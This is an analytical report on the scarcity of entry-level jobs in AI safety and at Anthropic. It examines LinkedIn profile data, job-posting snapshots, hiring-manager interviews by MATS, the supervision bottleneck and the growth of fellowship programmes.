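Anthropic's junior grades may include people with five or more years of work experience, in which case many of its "juniors" would not be entry-level by the two-year standard. Juniors may also be more common in technical jobs that the LinkedIn analysis left out. If 56% of roughly 5,000 staff are technical, about 1,000 technical employees are missing from Seb's 1,680, and many of them are probably researchers.

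It is also unclear what counts as experience in the profiles. Machine Heart calls it engineering experience, while BestHub calls it a work span. A span that starts with someone's first listed job could include a doctorate or a career break. People also write their own LinkedIn profiles, and some leave out short or early jobs.

The share of technical staff with doctorates depends heavily on who counts as technical. Only 13.7% of the engineers in the LinkedIn data had one, while Anthropic tells applicants on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that about half of its technical staff have PhDs. Researchers are more likely than engineers to have a doctorate, which may explain much of the difference. Anthropic may also have written that statement when it was smaller and more like a research group.

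Engineers hired early in their careers tend to have exceptional records. Of the 172 with less than six years' experience, half had done internships at companies such as Meta, Google or DeepMind, or at leading quantitative trading firms. For most graduates, those internships would be as hard to get as the job itself. Another 9% had moved from jobs at trading firms, often with medals from international programming competitions. About 6% (ten people) had done alignment fellowships.

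### What the vacancies ask for

Business Insider reviewed about 200 Anthropic vacancies in mid-2025, before the company's engineering teams began talking about needing fewer juniors. Most already asked for at least five years' experience.

Other employers were also asking for more experience. An April article in Fortune (2026) about graduates looking for work in technology reported that the share of postings open to people with two to four years' experience had fallen from 46% in mid-2022 to 40% in mid-2025. Up to 60% of postings elsewhere were therefore closed to people with that much experience, although some of those would have been for complete beginners. Anthropic probably asked for more experience than most employers, but it may not have been far from the norm.

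Employers do not always enforce the requirements they state. Anthropic encourages applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumés, and says that about half of its technical staff had not worked in machine learning before. Employers can also be stricter than their adverts. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, described companies that advertise junior jobs and then fill them with senior people.

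Job titles are a poor guide to seniority. In spring 2026, Anthropic's list of vacancies, *Join our team*, included clearly senior posts such as a "Senior+" software engineer for research tools and a "Staff" research engineer. But it also included a "Software Engineer, Safeguards", which could suit a capable newcomer or require ten years' experience. According to the LinkedIn analysis, 80% of the company's engineers have the title "Member of Technical Staff", whatever their seniority.

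Revelio Labs counted 954 active postings at Anthropic in 2026, up 95% on 2025, which implies about 490 that year. These cover every type of job. Revelio classifies only 29% of the company's workforce as engineering, and Anthropic's own study found that hiring in sales, finance and recruiting had outpaced technical hiring. Total vacancies nearly doubled, but that doesn't mean openings for junior engineers did too.

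The vacancy review and the LinkedIn profiles both show that beginners are scarce at Anthropic. They measure different things at different dates, so they can't be compared to find a trend. They also don't show that AI caused the scarcity. SignalFire's data, which ran to 2024, before Anthropic released Claude Code, already showed that new graduates made up only 7% of hires at the 15 largest technology companies and under 6% at start-ups backed by leading investors.

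The large companies were hiring fewer than half as many new graduates as in 2019. SignalFire thought the end of cheap money and the overhiring that went with it probably mattered more than AI. But companies hired more mid-level and senior people again in 2024, while graduate hiring kept falling. A shortage of money alone does not easily explain that difference, though cautious employers may prefer people who need no training.

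### Internships and residencies

Internships are one of the main ways that technology companies find graduates, but Anthropic's careers page still said on 23 November 2026 that the company did not offer any. Mike Krieger, then its chief product officer, told the Silicon Valley Girl podcast that the lack of a summer internship programme was one reason the company had hired fewer new graduates. By his account, part of the shortage of beginners comes from a recruitment choice unrelated to what Claude can do.

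Anthropic can manage without internships partly because other companies run them. Roughly 86 of the 172 less experienced engineers in the LinkedIn data had interned at a well-known technology or trading firm. This is close to the problem that Garicano and Rayo describe, in which one employer pays to train people and another hires them. If Google, Meta and the trading firms also decide that AI has made interns less useful and take fewer of them, Anthropic will have fewer tested young engineers to choose from.

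Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a remedy. Anthropic gives its staff shares, has a system to warn of jobs at risk, and tries to move people to new roles inside the company. But they write that protections for existing employees "will not benefit those not hired to begin with".

Anthropic's newest route into the company is for people who are already senior. The Anthropic Residency is a paid placement for professors, technical founders and staff-level engineers (a rank above senior engineer) who want to move into AI safety. Its latest round of applications closed on 22 November 2026. Anthropic offered pay equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or roughly $40,000 to $58,000 for a six-week placement. Applicants did not need a background in machine learning.

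That makes the Residency an unusual case of a lab training newcomers. A physics professor who joins has no more experience of alignment research than a graduate. Anthropic provides a mentor, talks and time for private study, so it is evidently willing to teach people machine learning. It selects them for their ability to plan a research programme and judge which problems are worth working on, which it says is increasingly what matters most in AI research.

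### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The evidence about Anthropic may not apply to its rivals. Hassabis's remark at Davos suggests that junior hiring was slowing at Google DeepMind, but his impression is much weaker evidence than a count of hires. DeepMind has at least taken interns, including some of the young engineers now at Anthropic. SignalFire's graduate figures include DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, but combine it with 14 other companies, so they cannot show DeepMind's own hiring.

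In SignalFire's separate data on the labs, 80% of the people Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor.

These figures are only indirect evidence about openings for beginners. A lab that loses a third of its recruits within two years has more posts to refill than one that loses a fifth, and some of those posts could go to juniors. But a lab that can attract experienced people from its competitors has less reason to train juniors. SignalFire found Anthropic particularly good at hiring senior researchers and engineers from companies such as Google, Meta and Stripe. OpenAI may have more reason to train juniors if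 it keeps losing senior staff to Anthropic, but the data do not show whether it fills their posts with juniors.

SignalFire also relied on LinkedIn profiles, and its figures are from 2023 and 2024. All three labs have changed a great deal since then.

### Hiring for safety teams

Anthropic's headline figures cover all its technical departments, so they are a poor guide to its small safety teams.

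The LinkedIn analysis offers weak evidence that safety teams may be more open to young people than the rest of engineering. Machine Heart describes a typical young recruit as having about four years' experience and going straight into a team working on safety or on reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding good results), but it gives no numbers for either team. The count of about ten engineers who came through alignment fellowships is firmer, but it is unclear how many of them work on safety.

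Clark's comments to Odd Lots suggest the opposite. He said that Claude agents can be very effective when an AI safety researcher gives, say, nine of them different research areas to pursue, but that without such direction they tend to follow formulaic lines of research that do little to advance the field. If a safety team works this way, it has less need for people to run experiments already set for them and more need for people who can think of good ones.

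The Residency is the clearest sign that Anthropic wants more senior people in safety research specifically. Its possible mentors include the heads of three of the company's alignment teams, and it aims to prepare every resident for full-time research there or elsewhere. But Anthropic presents it as an extension of its fellowship for newer researchers and has not said that residents will take fellows' places. Whether the two programs compete will depend largely on how much time mentors have for one-to-one guidance.

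## Job advertisements at AI safety organisations

*The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) reports that eight organisations working mainly on AI safety had 69 open roles on 17 June 2026, of which only about four were clearly open to people early in their careers. This is good evidence that these employers were advertising very few entry-level roles that day, but a count from a single date can't show a decline, despite the word "cliff" in the title.

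Entry-level jobs in AI safety also seem to have been scarce in 2023 and 2024, before coding agents could do much of a junior engineer's work. So AI agents probably did not start the shortage, though they may have made it worse.

### How the snapshot classified roles

GitHub user bg820 compiled the snapshot with a program that collected vacancies directly from the employers' recruitment software, so the count does not depend on which vacancies a job board lists. bg820 also published the raw data and the rules, which appear in *Method & limitations* (2026) on the same site.

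The program first checks each job title. Words such as "intern", "fellow" and "junior" mark a role as entry-level, while "senior", "principal", "lead", "head" and "manager" mark it as senior. A title with neither kind of word, such as "Research Engineer", gets no label. The program then looks for the minimum years of experience required. bg820 counts a role as early-career if its title contains an entry-level word or the employer asks for two years or less.

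By these rules, 6% of the roles (about four) were early-career and 46% (about 32) had senior titles, which leaves at least 33 with neither label. Some of these were surely closed to beginners. Apollo Research, for instance, advertised a governance research job with no seniority word in its title but a minimum of six years' experience. Others may have been open to a strong graduate. The 6% therefore covers only the roles openly advertised to beginners, and the share for which employers would have accepted one could be considerably higher.

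Only 11 of the 69 adverts gave a minimum number of years, and the median among those was four. The program records the smallest figure it finds, so an employer asking for five years of engineering and one of management would count as asking for one. The stated minimum may also matter less than it appears to. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations (*Survey results*, 2025). Several said that one to three years of relevant experience plus a short course or fellowship could be enough, though not for technical research.

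### How far 6% can be trusted

Only four of the 69 roles were early-career, so chance could have a large effect on their share. If the roles were a random sample from a much larger pool of vacancies, the 95% range for the early-career share would be roughly 2% to 14%.

bg820 took every vacancy at employers whose systems the program could read, so the 69 roles are not a random sample. According to the site's *Coverage roster* (2026), 24 were at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Another 15 were at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and field-building nonprofit, and 12 were at Apollo Research. These three employers account for 51 of the roles, so one company's plans can shift the result. If Goodfire had also advertised four internships, the early-career share would have been 11% instead of 6%.

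The snapshot omits many employers. bg820 had yet to add Redwood Research, GovAI, Apart Research and Palisade Research, and the snapshot does not seem to have been repeated. The roster also lacks the research organisations FAR AI and Constellation, which had 17 and 15 open roles respectively in November 2026, according to the 80,000 Hours directory. Those 32 roles equal nearly half the snapshot's total.

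Universities are missing too, and they offer some of the most junior research posts. *Jobs* (2026), a list of vacancies from March, applied the label "entry-level" to a doctoral position in AI safety at Stuttgart, a research assistant post in Bonn and even a postdoctoral job in Potsdam, which shows how loosely people use the term.

Including fellowships at organisations outside the sample could also change the early-career share. 80,000 Hours' *Apart Research* page listed four openings in June, one of them a fellowship, and a later page for GovAI listed two, both fellowships. If the snapshot had included all six openings and counted the fellowships as early-career, the share would have been 7 out of 75, or 9%, even though none of the six was an entry-level job.

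bg820 argues that the snapshot probably understates how hard it is to get in, because employers often fill senior posts without advertising them. Those posts would lower only the junior share, not the number of junior openings. Employers may also hire some juniors without an advert, for example by keeping on a fellow whose placement has ended.

### What the senior jobs were

Many of the senior titles were for jobs outside research. Jobera's *Aisafety* (2026) lists 15 openings at CAIS in April, the same number as in the June snapshot. Nine of the titles contain one of bg820's senior words, and none is for a research job. They include a head of video, a head of social media, a chief of staff and a director of development. The three research openings are for a scientist, an engineer and an intern.

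Goodfire was also hiring for business roles. Startups Gallery's *Goodfire* (2026) lists two account executives, a recruiter and a technical product marketing manager among the company's newest vacancies in mid-June. The marketing job would count as senior because its title includes the word "manager".

Some roles with senior titles were open to fairly junior people. 80,000 Hours labels each listing with the experience it thinks the job needs. Its *Center for AI Safety* page marks a "Senior Manager, Strategy and Operations" role as suitable for people with one to four years. In the March list, a "Principal, Special Projects" role at CAIS and a "Community Lead" role at BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, have the same label. The 46% therefore overstates how many of these jobs require many years of experience.

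The early-career roles may not all have been research jobs either. Built In London's *Apollo Research* page lists a bookkeeping job that asked for at least two years' experience, which could count as early-career under bg820's rules. The CAIS internship would also count, but it is temporary. A graduate looking for a long-term research job may have had fewer than four options among the 69.

Feeds like these can also contain entries that are not tied to a specific job. CAIS had an "Expression of Interest" entry, and its research engineer advert had been up for 43 months. Goodfire has a standing "General Interest" advert. Such entries increase the total and so slightly reduce the early-career share.

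### The comparison with Anthropic

bg820 found a nearly identical early-career share among Anthropic's vacancies and took this as a sign that the shortage extends across the field. The comparison is weak because, as bg820 acknowledges, most of Anthropic's vacancies are not for safety work. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, also found that frontier labs were rapidly adding go-to-market roles, the jobs involved in selling a product.

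A low share of entry-level adverts may be normal for technology employers. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, classified 4.5% of US software development adverts as entry-level in the first quarter of 2026, and 69.3% as senior. Its 4.5% is not directly comparable with bg820's 6%, because Indeed classifies adverts by the tasks and training involved, and its entry-level jobs typically need no more than a year's experience. Still, the two figures give little reason to think AI safety organisations are unusually closed to beginners.

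Indeed's data show that the senior share of technology adverts rose by about 9 percentage points between 2019 and 2025. The mid-level share fell by 7.7 points and the entry-level share by just over one. Entry-level adverts were already rare, though, so a one-point fall could be a large proportional drop in their share.

A better test of bg820's claim would use only the labs' safety jobs. In November, 80,000 Hours listed 39 safety, policy and security roles at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI. These 95 roles outnumber all the jobs in the snapshot, and their early-career share would be much better evidence about the field than Anthropic's sales vacancies are.

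### Earlier years on the 80,000 Hours job board

The 80,000 Hours job board is probably the best source for an earlier baseline. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports an average of 63 AI-related listings a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024. Jobs for people with one to four or five to nine years' experience were the most common and grew the most. Entry-level and very senior jobs were less common. 80,000 Hours added that employers often wanted very experienced people but might not advertise for them.

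Weronika (2026), a fellow on the Astra programme, analysed 3,654 AI safety and security listings that the board carried between March 2023 and March 2026. Combined with the earlier averages, that total implies about 120 listings a month since the start of 2025. This figure is rough because the two analyses may define AI jobs differently and 80,000 Hours has become better at finding them. At that rate, the number of junior adverts would have fallen since 2024 only if their share of listings had dropped by more than an eighth.

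Weronika sorted the listings by skill and type of employer, not by experience. The closest measure of experience is a count of 349 leadership roles, just under 10% of the total. The snapshot's 46% is much higher partly because Weronika searched for words such as "chief", "head" and "director" but not for "senior", "lead" or "manager". Weronika's listings came from 540 organisations, compared with eight for the snapshot.

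An early count of roles by experience level exists, but it is a poor baseline. *Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists*, a forum post from May 2023, counted 72 research and software engineering roles in AI safety on the board, of which 28 (39%) were entry-level. That share and the snapshot's 6% measure different things, so the gap between them is not evidence of a collapse. The board lists fellowships and courses as well as jobs, and it can label one listing as suitable for several experience levels. 80,000 Hours described entry-level listings as relatively uncommon in 2023 and 2024, so the forum count probably used a broad definition.

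Biosecurity, another field on the board, shows how much the definition matters. Conor Barnes, who manages the board, broke down its 287 biosecurity listings from 2025 by experience label. The same listings give very different early-career shares:

| Listings counted as early-career | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level only | 32 | 11% |
| Entry-level, or entry-level and 1–4 years | 44 | 15% |
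| Any label that includes people with 1–4 years, plus entry-level | 154 | 54% |

None of these matches a two-year limit, because the board puts one year's experience in the same group as four. A researcher would have to read the adverts to separate the two.

The board's listing rules have also changed. 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced in July that the board would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, while keeping junior ones and slightly widening the criteria for them. The junior share of the whole board will therefore rise even if no employer changes its hiring. A study of AI safety jobs can avoid this problem by leaving out those three fields. 80,000 Hours has shared three years of AI listings with Weronika, who hopes to repeat the analysis in a year. Adding the experience labels to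 that dataset would give the field its first proper measure of the trend in junior adverts.

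## Interviews with hiring managers and with applicants

Few advertised AI safety jobs are open to beginners (AIS Hiring Snapshot put the share at 6%). In interviews, people who hire for safety teams usually say this is because they have too few experienced researchers to supervise newcomers. They had this problem before AI agents could do much research work. Many now also expect agents to take over tasks they once gave to juniors.

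Although both explanations suggest that employers want senior staff, people with 15 years or more in other professions also struggle to get into the field. Employers seem to want people who already know AI safety well enough to work with little help, and a 26-year-old researcher may fit that description better than a 50-year-old manager.

### What safety teams wanted in 2024

The most detailed interviews come from MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, published in May 2024, yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others. They sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments within an existing research agenda and use each result to choose the next experiment. Connectors open new lines of research by linking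 theories about AI risk to experiments that could test them. Amplifiers can do useful research but contribute most by managing people and projects.

Most organisations wanted Iterators. The labs' safety teams had large backlogs of experiments and preferred experienced Iterators who could design and run a series of them. They also required very strong programming skills, because a weaker developer could easily get lost in a lab's huge codebase. Organisations with fewer than ten staff would accept Iterators with some, but not necessarily much, experience. According to yams and colleagues, even inexperienced Iterators could contribute a great deal to a team with many experiments to run. In 2024, then, a technically strong beginner had a realistic chance of working in the field, at least outside the labs.

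Few employers wanted Connectors, although many applicants to MATS hoped to become one. Most small organisations had formed around one founder's ideas and needed people to test them. One interviewee complained that there were already plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

One reader of the study objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The objection is fair, because someone with a promising new agenda may start an organisation and hire other people, and a survey of existing employers would miss those jobs.

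### What changed by late 2025

John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. The main changes were in what employers expected to need later.

| | Spring 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 31 | 23 |
| Iterators | Most wanted by labs and small organisations | Still strongly preferred |
| Connectors | Little demand | Most technical organisations expect them to become more valuable within two years |
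| Amplifiers | Most wanted by organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Demand growing, especially in governance and policy |
| Forecasts | No consistent direction | Less demand for junior technical execution within two to five years |

Teichman later added that labs still wanted Iterators but admitted that AI would largely replace their skills within a few years. The labs were therefore looking for people who were part Connector and part Iterator, or at least for Iterators with exceptional research taste, which is the ability to choose promising questions and scope projects without constant guidance. Interviewees considered research taste perhaps the most important missing skill, and the hardest to teach.

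Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, made a different forecast in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said that hardly anyone was hiring Connectors and that Amplifiers would probably become the most wanted type within a year or two. Both forecasts have routine experimental work losing value, but a newcomer would prepare for Kidd's by learning to manage people and for that of Teichman's interviewees by learning to design research agendas.

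There is little evidence on how accurate such forecasts are. MATS never formally checked whether its 2024 findings held up, although Teichman's impression was that they were broadly right. Demand for junior staff may fall faster at the labs than forecast. Engineering and research teams at Anthropic had given junior posts lower priority by April 2026, a few months after the interviews.

Comparing the two studies is also an imperfect way to measure change. Interviewees in 2024 spoke anonymously, and MATS has not published which organisations took part in both rounds, so some of the difference could come from interviewing different people. Teichman describes the second study as a synthesis of impressions, and it gives almost no counts. Neither study recorded whom the employers later hired, and a manager who prefers experienced researchers may still hire a beginner if no experienced one applies.

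MATS also has a stake in the results. It trains people for these employers, so it benefits if they believe the second study's claim that fellowships are an important source of recruits. It has less to gain from predicting that demand for junior technical work will fall, because many of its trainees are early in their careers.

### Why few supervisors means few junior jobs

According to Teichman's interviewees, each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before supervision gets worse. Employers can't quickly fix this with money, because the field has few senior researchers to recruit. They therefore choose people who need very little supervision.

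An invented nonprofit shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose its senior researchers can spare 12 hours a week in total for supervision. A beginner needs three hours a week and an independent researcher needs one. If the nonprofit fills every post it can afford, this is the largest number of beginners it can take:

| Posts it can afford | Most beginners | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|
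| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 |

The nonprofit could fill every post with beginners if it had money for four, but if it had money for twelve, it would have no time to supervise any beginners. More funding can therefore reduce junior hiring if the time available for supervision stays the same. The nonprofit might not find twelve independent researchers, and it could then either hire some beginners or leave posts empty. Hiring managers have told Kidd that they have the money and a clear need but that applicants fall short of their standard, which suggests that some managers leave posts empty.

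A bad choice also costs more when supervision is scarce. That is one reason employers rely heavily on references from researchers they trust.

Fast growth makes the problem worse. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling each year. At that rate, even if nobody leaves, two-thirds of the team will have been there for less than a year. One person on the team had 18 direct reports, and meeting each for an hour a week would take nearly half of a 40-hour week. According to Kidd, employers ask whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management, and whether that person could soon manage others.

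Supervision was already scarce before today's AI agents. *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* describes a scheme, begun before ChatGPT came out, in which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger tried to mentor more people than he could manage alone. Another organisation handled the interviews and logistics for him, but meeting each of the 14 participants for half an hour a week would still have taken seven hours. The scheme grew into MATS.

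By 2024, people in the field often said that its main constraint was a lack of research leaders. MATS began its first study partly to test this claim, and yams and colleagues found it only somewhat true. It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even there, skill with people often mattered more than research vision. Teichman's interviewees described a more widespread shortage. It may have grown as more newcomers arrived, or the two sets of interviewees may have had different experiences.

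Internal limits on staff numbers, rather than a lack of supervision, prevent some hiring. Some larger organisations told MATS that they had room for more people but that these limits stopped them from hiring. For example, Anthropic's Alignment Finetuning team, which trains models to show better moral reasoning and honesty, had filled its allocation for 2025 but left its application form open for later, according to its job advert.

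### AI agents as a second cause

The need for supervision limits junior hiring because beginners take up senior researchers' time. AI agents could also limit it by doing the junior work that made supervision worthwhile. These causes are separate, but an employer could easily face both at once.

Some lab teams told MATS that how they worked had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards agents that build entire features on their own. They said senior engineers used these tools much better. Experienced engineers notice when an agent has designed something badly and correct it, while juniors often accept the result and build tangled code that someone later has to rewrite. If a senior engineer does the rewriting, the agent has also increased the time it takes to supervise the junior.

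Anthropic's study of coding sessions only partly supports this account, because most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate level. A junior who is past the novice stage may therefore be less of a risk than these managers suggest. Kidd also thinks young people have an advantage, because they have often spent more time with the newest tools than people whose employers were slow to adopt them.

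If supervision is the main constraint, an organisation that appoints more managers should hire more juniors. If agents have made junior work less valuable, its new managers might oversee agents instead. Researchers could test this by following organisations after they appoint research managers, but nobody seems to have done so yet.

Agents could also let each senior researcher supervise more juniors. A junior who can get quick answers from an agent needs less of a senior researcher's time, and some juniors at Anthropic already ask colleagues fewer questions. It is unclear whether this helps them become independent researchers, since the trials of AI's effect on learning gave mixed results.

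### Safety jobs that labs fill from inside

At the frontier labs, developing a safety method and building it into a product are separate jobs. A researcher might find a way to make a model refuse dangerous requests. An engineer then has to build that method into the product without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right.

According to MATS, labs fill these product roles largely from their existing engineering staff, who already know the company's systems. The roles require skills that people usually develop over years in industry, and outsiders can't easily practise the work because they don't have access to a lab's products in development. Someone finishing a fellowship has a better chance of a research role, particularly if they specialise in an area such as testing what language models can do.

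Labs may never advertise these safety jobs, so one way to get one is to join a lab as an ordinary engineer. This has probably become harder at Anthropic, since juniors now make up only 9% of technical hires. The interviews do not show how many safety jobs labs fill this way.

### The shortage of research managers

Research managers free senior researchers to focus on research. In a comment on the 2024 study, a co-author estimated that each new manager lets a team take on five to ten more Iterators, if it can find them. Some interviewees said they wanted 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

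80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* calls research management a substantial bottleneck. It says research managers are scarce because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. It also argues that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well.

Kidd, whose views 80,000 Hours was passing on, has elsewhere made the job sound harder to enter. He told The Cognitive Revolution that employers want excellent people managers who also have research experience, and compared this to trying to hit two bullseyes. On the Into AI Safety podcast, he said that Amplifiers resemble technical program managers, who need to understand engineering well enough to work with engineers. An executive coach might need a good deal of technical study to meet that standard.

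Some employers split the job so that no one has to excel at both research and management. Google DeepMind, for example, has separate research leads and people managers. Others promote one of their own researchers to manager, which fills the post but takes that person away from research.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, is an example of how a shortage of managers can change. In *Circuits Updates*, Olah, Carter and colleagues (2024) reported that the team had 17 people in April 2024, after hiring ten the year before, and that managers were its most important hiring need at the time. In its advert, *Team Manager, Interpretability*, the team explained that its three subteams needed more help managing projects and people as they grew.

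By January 2026, the team no longer had any open posts for research managers, according to its notice *Research Manager, Interpretability*. It was still recruiting scientists and engineers. It had presumably hired or promoted enough managers, or decided that it could do without more. Few nonprofits could fill their own manager posts by matching the salary on the notice, $340,000 to $425,000 a year.

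Across Anthropic, the junior share of technical hires fell. If a lack of managers were all that held back junior hiring, the company should have been hiring more beginners by then. This is only a hint that more managers would not be enough to bring back junior jobs, because hiring on the interpretability team may have changed differently from hiring in the rest of the company.

### Generalists

In spring 2026, Kairos, a nonprofit that supports university AI safety groups, said generalists were harder to find than researchers. Many people in AI safety use "generalist" for anyone whose main job is not research or policy analysis, such as programme managers, operations staff, recruiters and communications specialists. Kairos drew on its own hiring and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders. It said a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a generalist post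 may attract hundreds of applicants but only zero to five who meet the main requirements.

Those requirements include general competence, strong commitment to the mission and good knowledge of AI safety. Kairos doesn't apply them to every post. It thinks a finance or legal specialist can usually do the job without knowing the field, but someone running a research programme can't.

Kidd gave Haimes a more optimistic account of operations hiring. MATS had recently hired 2% to 3% of its operations applicants, and Kidd saw no sign that qualified people were avoiding the work. The underlying numbers may not differ much. If five of 300 applicants are suitable (1.7%), an employer with one post to fill has four more suitable people than it needs. The shortage appears when the same five people apply to several employers, because each employer counts them again.

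Kairos described the shortage of generalists while announcing a programme to train them, so it had a reason to stress the problem. It wants to train ambitious junior people for these jobs and thinks they can learn fairly quickly. The shortage is therefore not necessarily one of people with long experience.

A late April 2026 review of about three years of posts and documents on AI safety hiring broadly agrees with both MATS and Kairos. It found plenty of programmes that train young researchers, but too few senior researchers to mentor them and too few experienced operations leaders. It found very little recent evidence on policy and governance, but older posts and some unpublished data suggested a need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators.

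These sources agree partly because they overlap. The review's author warned that most of it drew heavily on Kidd and MATS, and 80,000 Hours was also reporting Kidd's views. The shortage reported in four places may therefore rest on one organisation's interviews and the opinions of one of its directors. Kairos is the best separate check because it did its own research, but it also trains people for the field.

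### Experienced people who can't get in

In 2026, interviewers who were themselves trying to move into AI safety spoke to 18 professionals making the same change. The professionals averaged about 15 years' experience in fields such as law, government, health care and technology. Thirteen called it the most complicated career change they had made. One applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total.

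At least three applicants had left stable, well-paid jobs to attempt the change. Seven eventually felt unable to keep trying. A commenter on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* suggested that months of volunteering, networking and unpaid writing may favor people who can afford to wait, even if someone with a family to support would do the job better.

The interviewers also spoke to seven people who lead organisations or match candidates with jobs. One organisation received 670 applications for one special projects role, which gives an average applicant a 0.15% chance. Another hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people in each round who looked ready for the next stage. If only one can be hired, at least 19 will be rejected however good they are. Many of the experienced professionals' rejections may therefore be due more to the number of applicants than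 to any dislike of outsiders.

Employers also had reasons not to treat a long career as a sign of ability. At one organisation, candidates with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Recruiters complained of CVs that matched the advert too perfectly to be real. One found that some applicants couldn't talk about the experience they had listed.

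The 18 professionals probably had a harder time than average. Most came to the interviewers through an earlier article about how hard it was to enter the field, which would have appealed to people who were struggling. The interviewers didn't separate those who had found jobs from those still looking. But many experienced people want to make this move. Successif's *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* draws on more than 400 sessions with over 200 mid-career and senior professionals.

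### Seniority in years and seniority in the field

The interviews make more sense if we separate the length of someone's career from their experience in AI safety.

| | New to AI safety | Experienced in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Short career | A new computer science graduate | A 26-year-old who has led several alignment projects |
| Long career | A hospital manager with 15 years' experience | The head of a lab's safety team |

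Research teams that ask for someone senior often mean anyone in the right-hand column. The 26-year-old can choose a research question and work on it alone, which is what a team without spare supervisors needs. The hospital manager may be much better at running a department but would still have to learn which research matters and why.

*Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* draws on conversations with dozens of professionals who took an introductory course, applied for jobs in the field and were rejected early, sometimes even for junior roles. It suggests that the least obvious reason is a lack of "context", the background knowledge people gain by working in a field.

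People disagree about how long it takes to acquire this context. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) suggests that a week of reading and a weekend workshop could teach a mid-career professional a reasonable amount. A sceptical commenter thought an operations hire might need only the basics at first, but that most people need help to understand viewpoints very different from their own. In earlier interviews with AI safety employers, several people thought a capable senior professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs within weeks. One organisation had hired someone with no AI safety experience to work with outside institutions, who learned enough about the field within weeks and has made the organisation much more efficient.

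This disagreement affects the case for hiring experienced outsiders. If they can learn the field from books and workshops, hiring them helps get around the shortage of supervisors. If they need a mentor to explain it, they compete with graduates for the same few hours of supervision. How much help they need probably depends on the job. Someone who organises conferences needs less than someone who decides which research projects to stop.

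Employers already accept some kinds of outside experience. In 2024, yams and colleagues found that organisations often successfully hired Amplifiers who had little previous contact with AI safety. The Anthropic Residency takes people who have never worked in the field. MATS found that governance teams particularly lacked people with direct experience of government, because many technically strong candidates didn't know how agencies and legislatures work.

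Even so, people with the right experience can be turned away. A public health specialist with a career of more than 20 years, mostly in government, said several people had told them that former officials were too rigid for AI safety work. Three employers in the 2026 interviews said they had trouble judging qualifications from outside the field. Nine candidates didn't know what employers were looking for.

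Grantmaking is the clearest case in which organisations have chosen beginners over experienced outsiders. Between 30 and 60 people worldwide decide which AI safety projects receive philanthropic money, and many of them started the job early in their careers. One grantmaker said that funders often have to choose between a young person who shares their aims and an experienced person from elsewhere, and that the young person is usually the better choice. That grantmaker also started young, and may favour people with a similar history. Critics have questioned whether people who have never worked in advocacy should judge advocacy projects. Funders are hiring more grantmakers: Longview Philanthropy went from four to ten in a year, and the technical AI safety team at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, tripled. These are still very few jobs, so the growth does little for most of the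 graduates trying to enter the field.

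## Fellowships: places, selection and what fellows do next

AI safety organisations advertise few junior jobs, but fellowship programmes have taken on many more people since 2023. At MATS, the best-known programme, applications have grown even faster than places. Most early fellows seem to have stayed in the field. But they came from small cohorts, and some of the figures cover only alumni who answered a survey, so their success is weak evidence of how the much larger number of people finishing in 2026 will fare.

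Fellowships can pay as well as junior jobs, but most last only three to five months. After that, many fellows have to apply for something else.

### How many places there are

MATS had 60 fellows and 15 mentors in summer 2023, according to Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023). MATS's *Summer 2026* reports 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that summer's programme, the largest so far. MATS also moved from two cohorts a year to three in 2026. If each cohort had 120 fellows, there would be 360 places a year, about three times as many as in 2023.

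The number of fellows per mentor at MATS fell from four to just over one, so the program grew by recruiting more mentors, who are scarce across the field.

Anthropic planned its fellowship as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025. By autumn 2026, more than 200 people had taken part, according to Anthropic's programme page. Some of the later growth may be outside safety research. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) advertised fellowships in reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems, alongside safety, security and economics. It described some projects as focused on capabilities, or making models more able.

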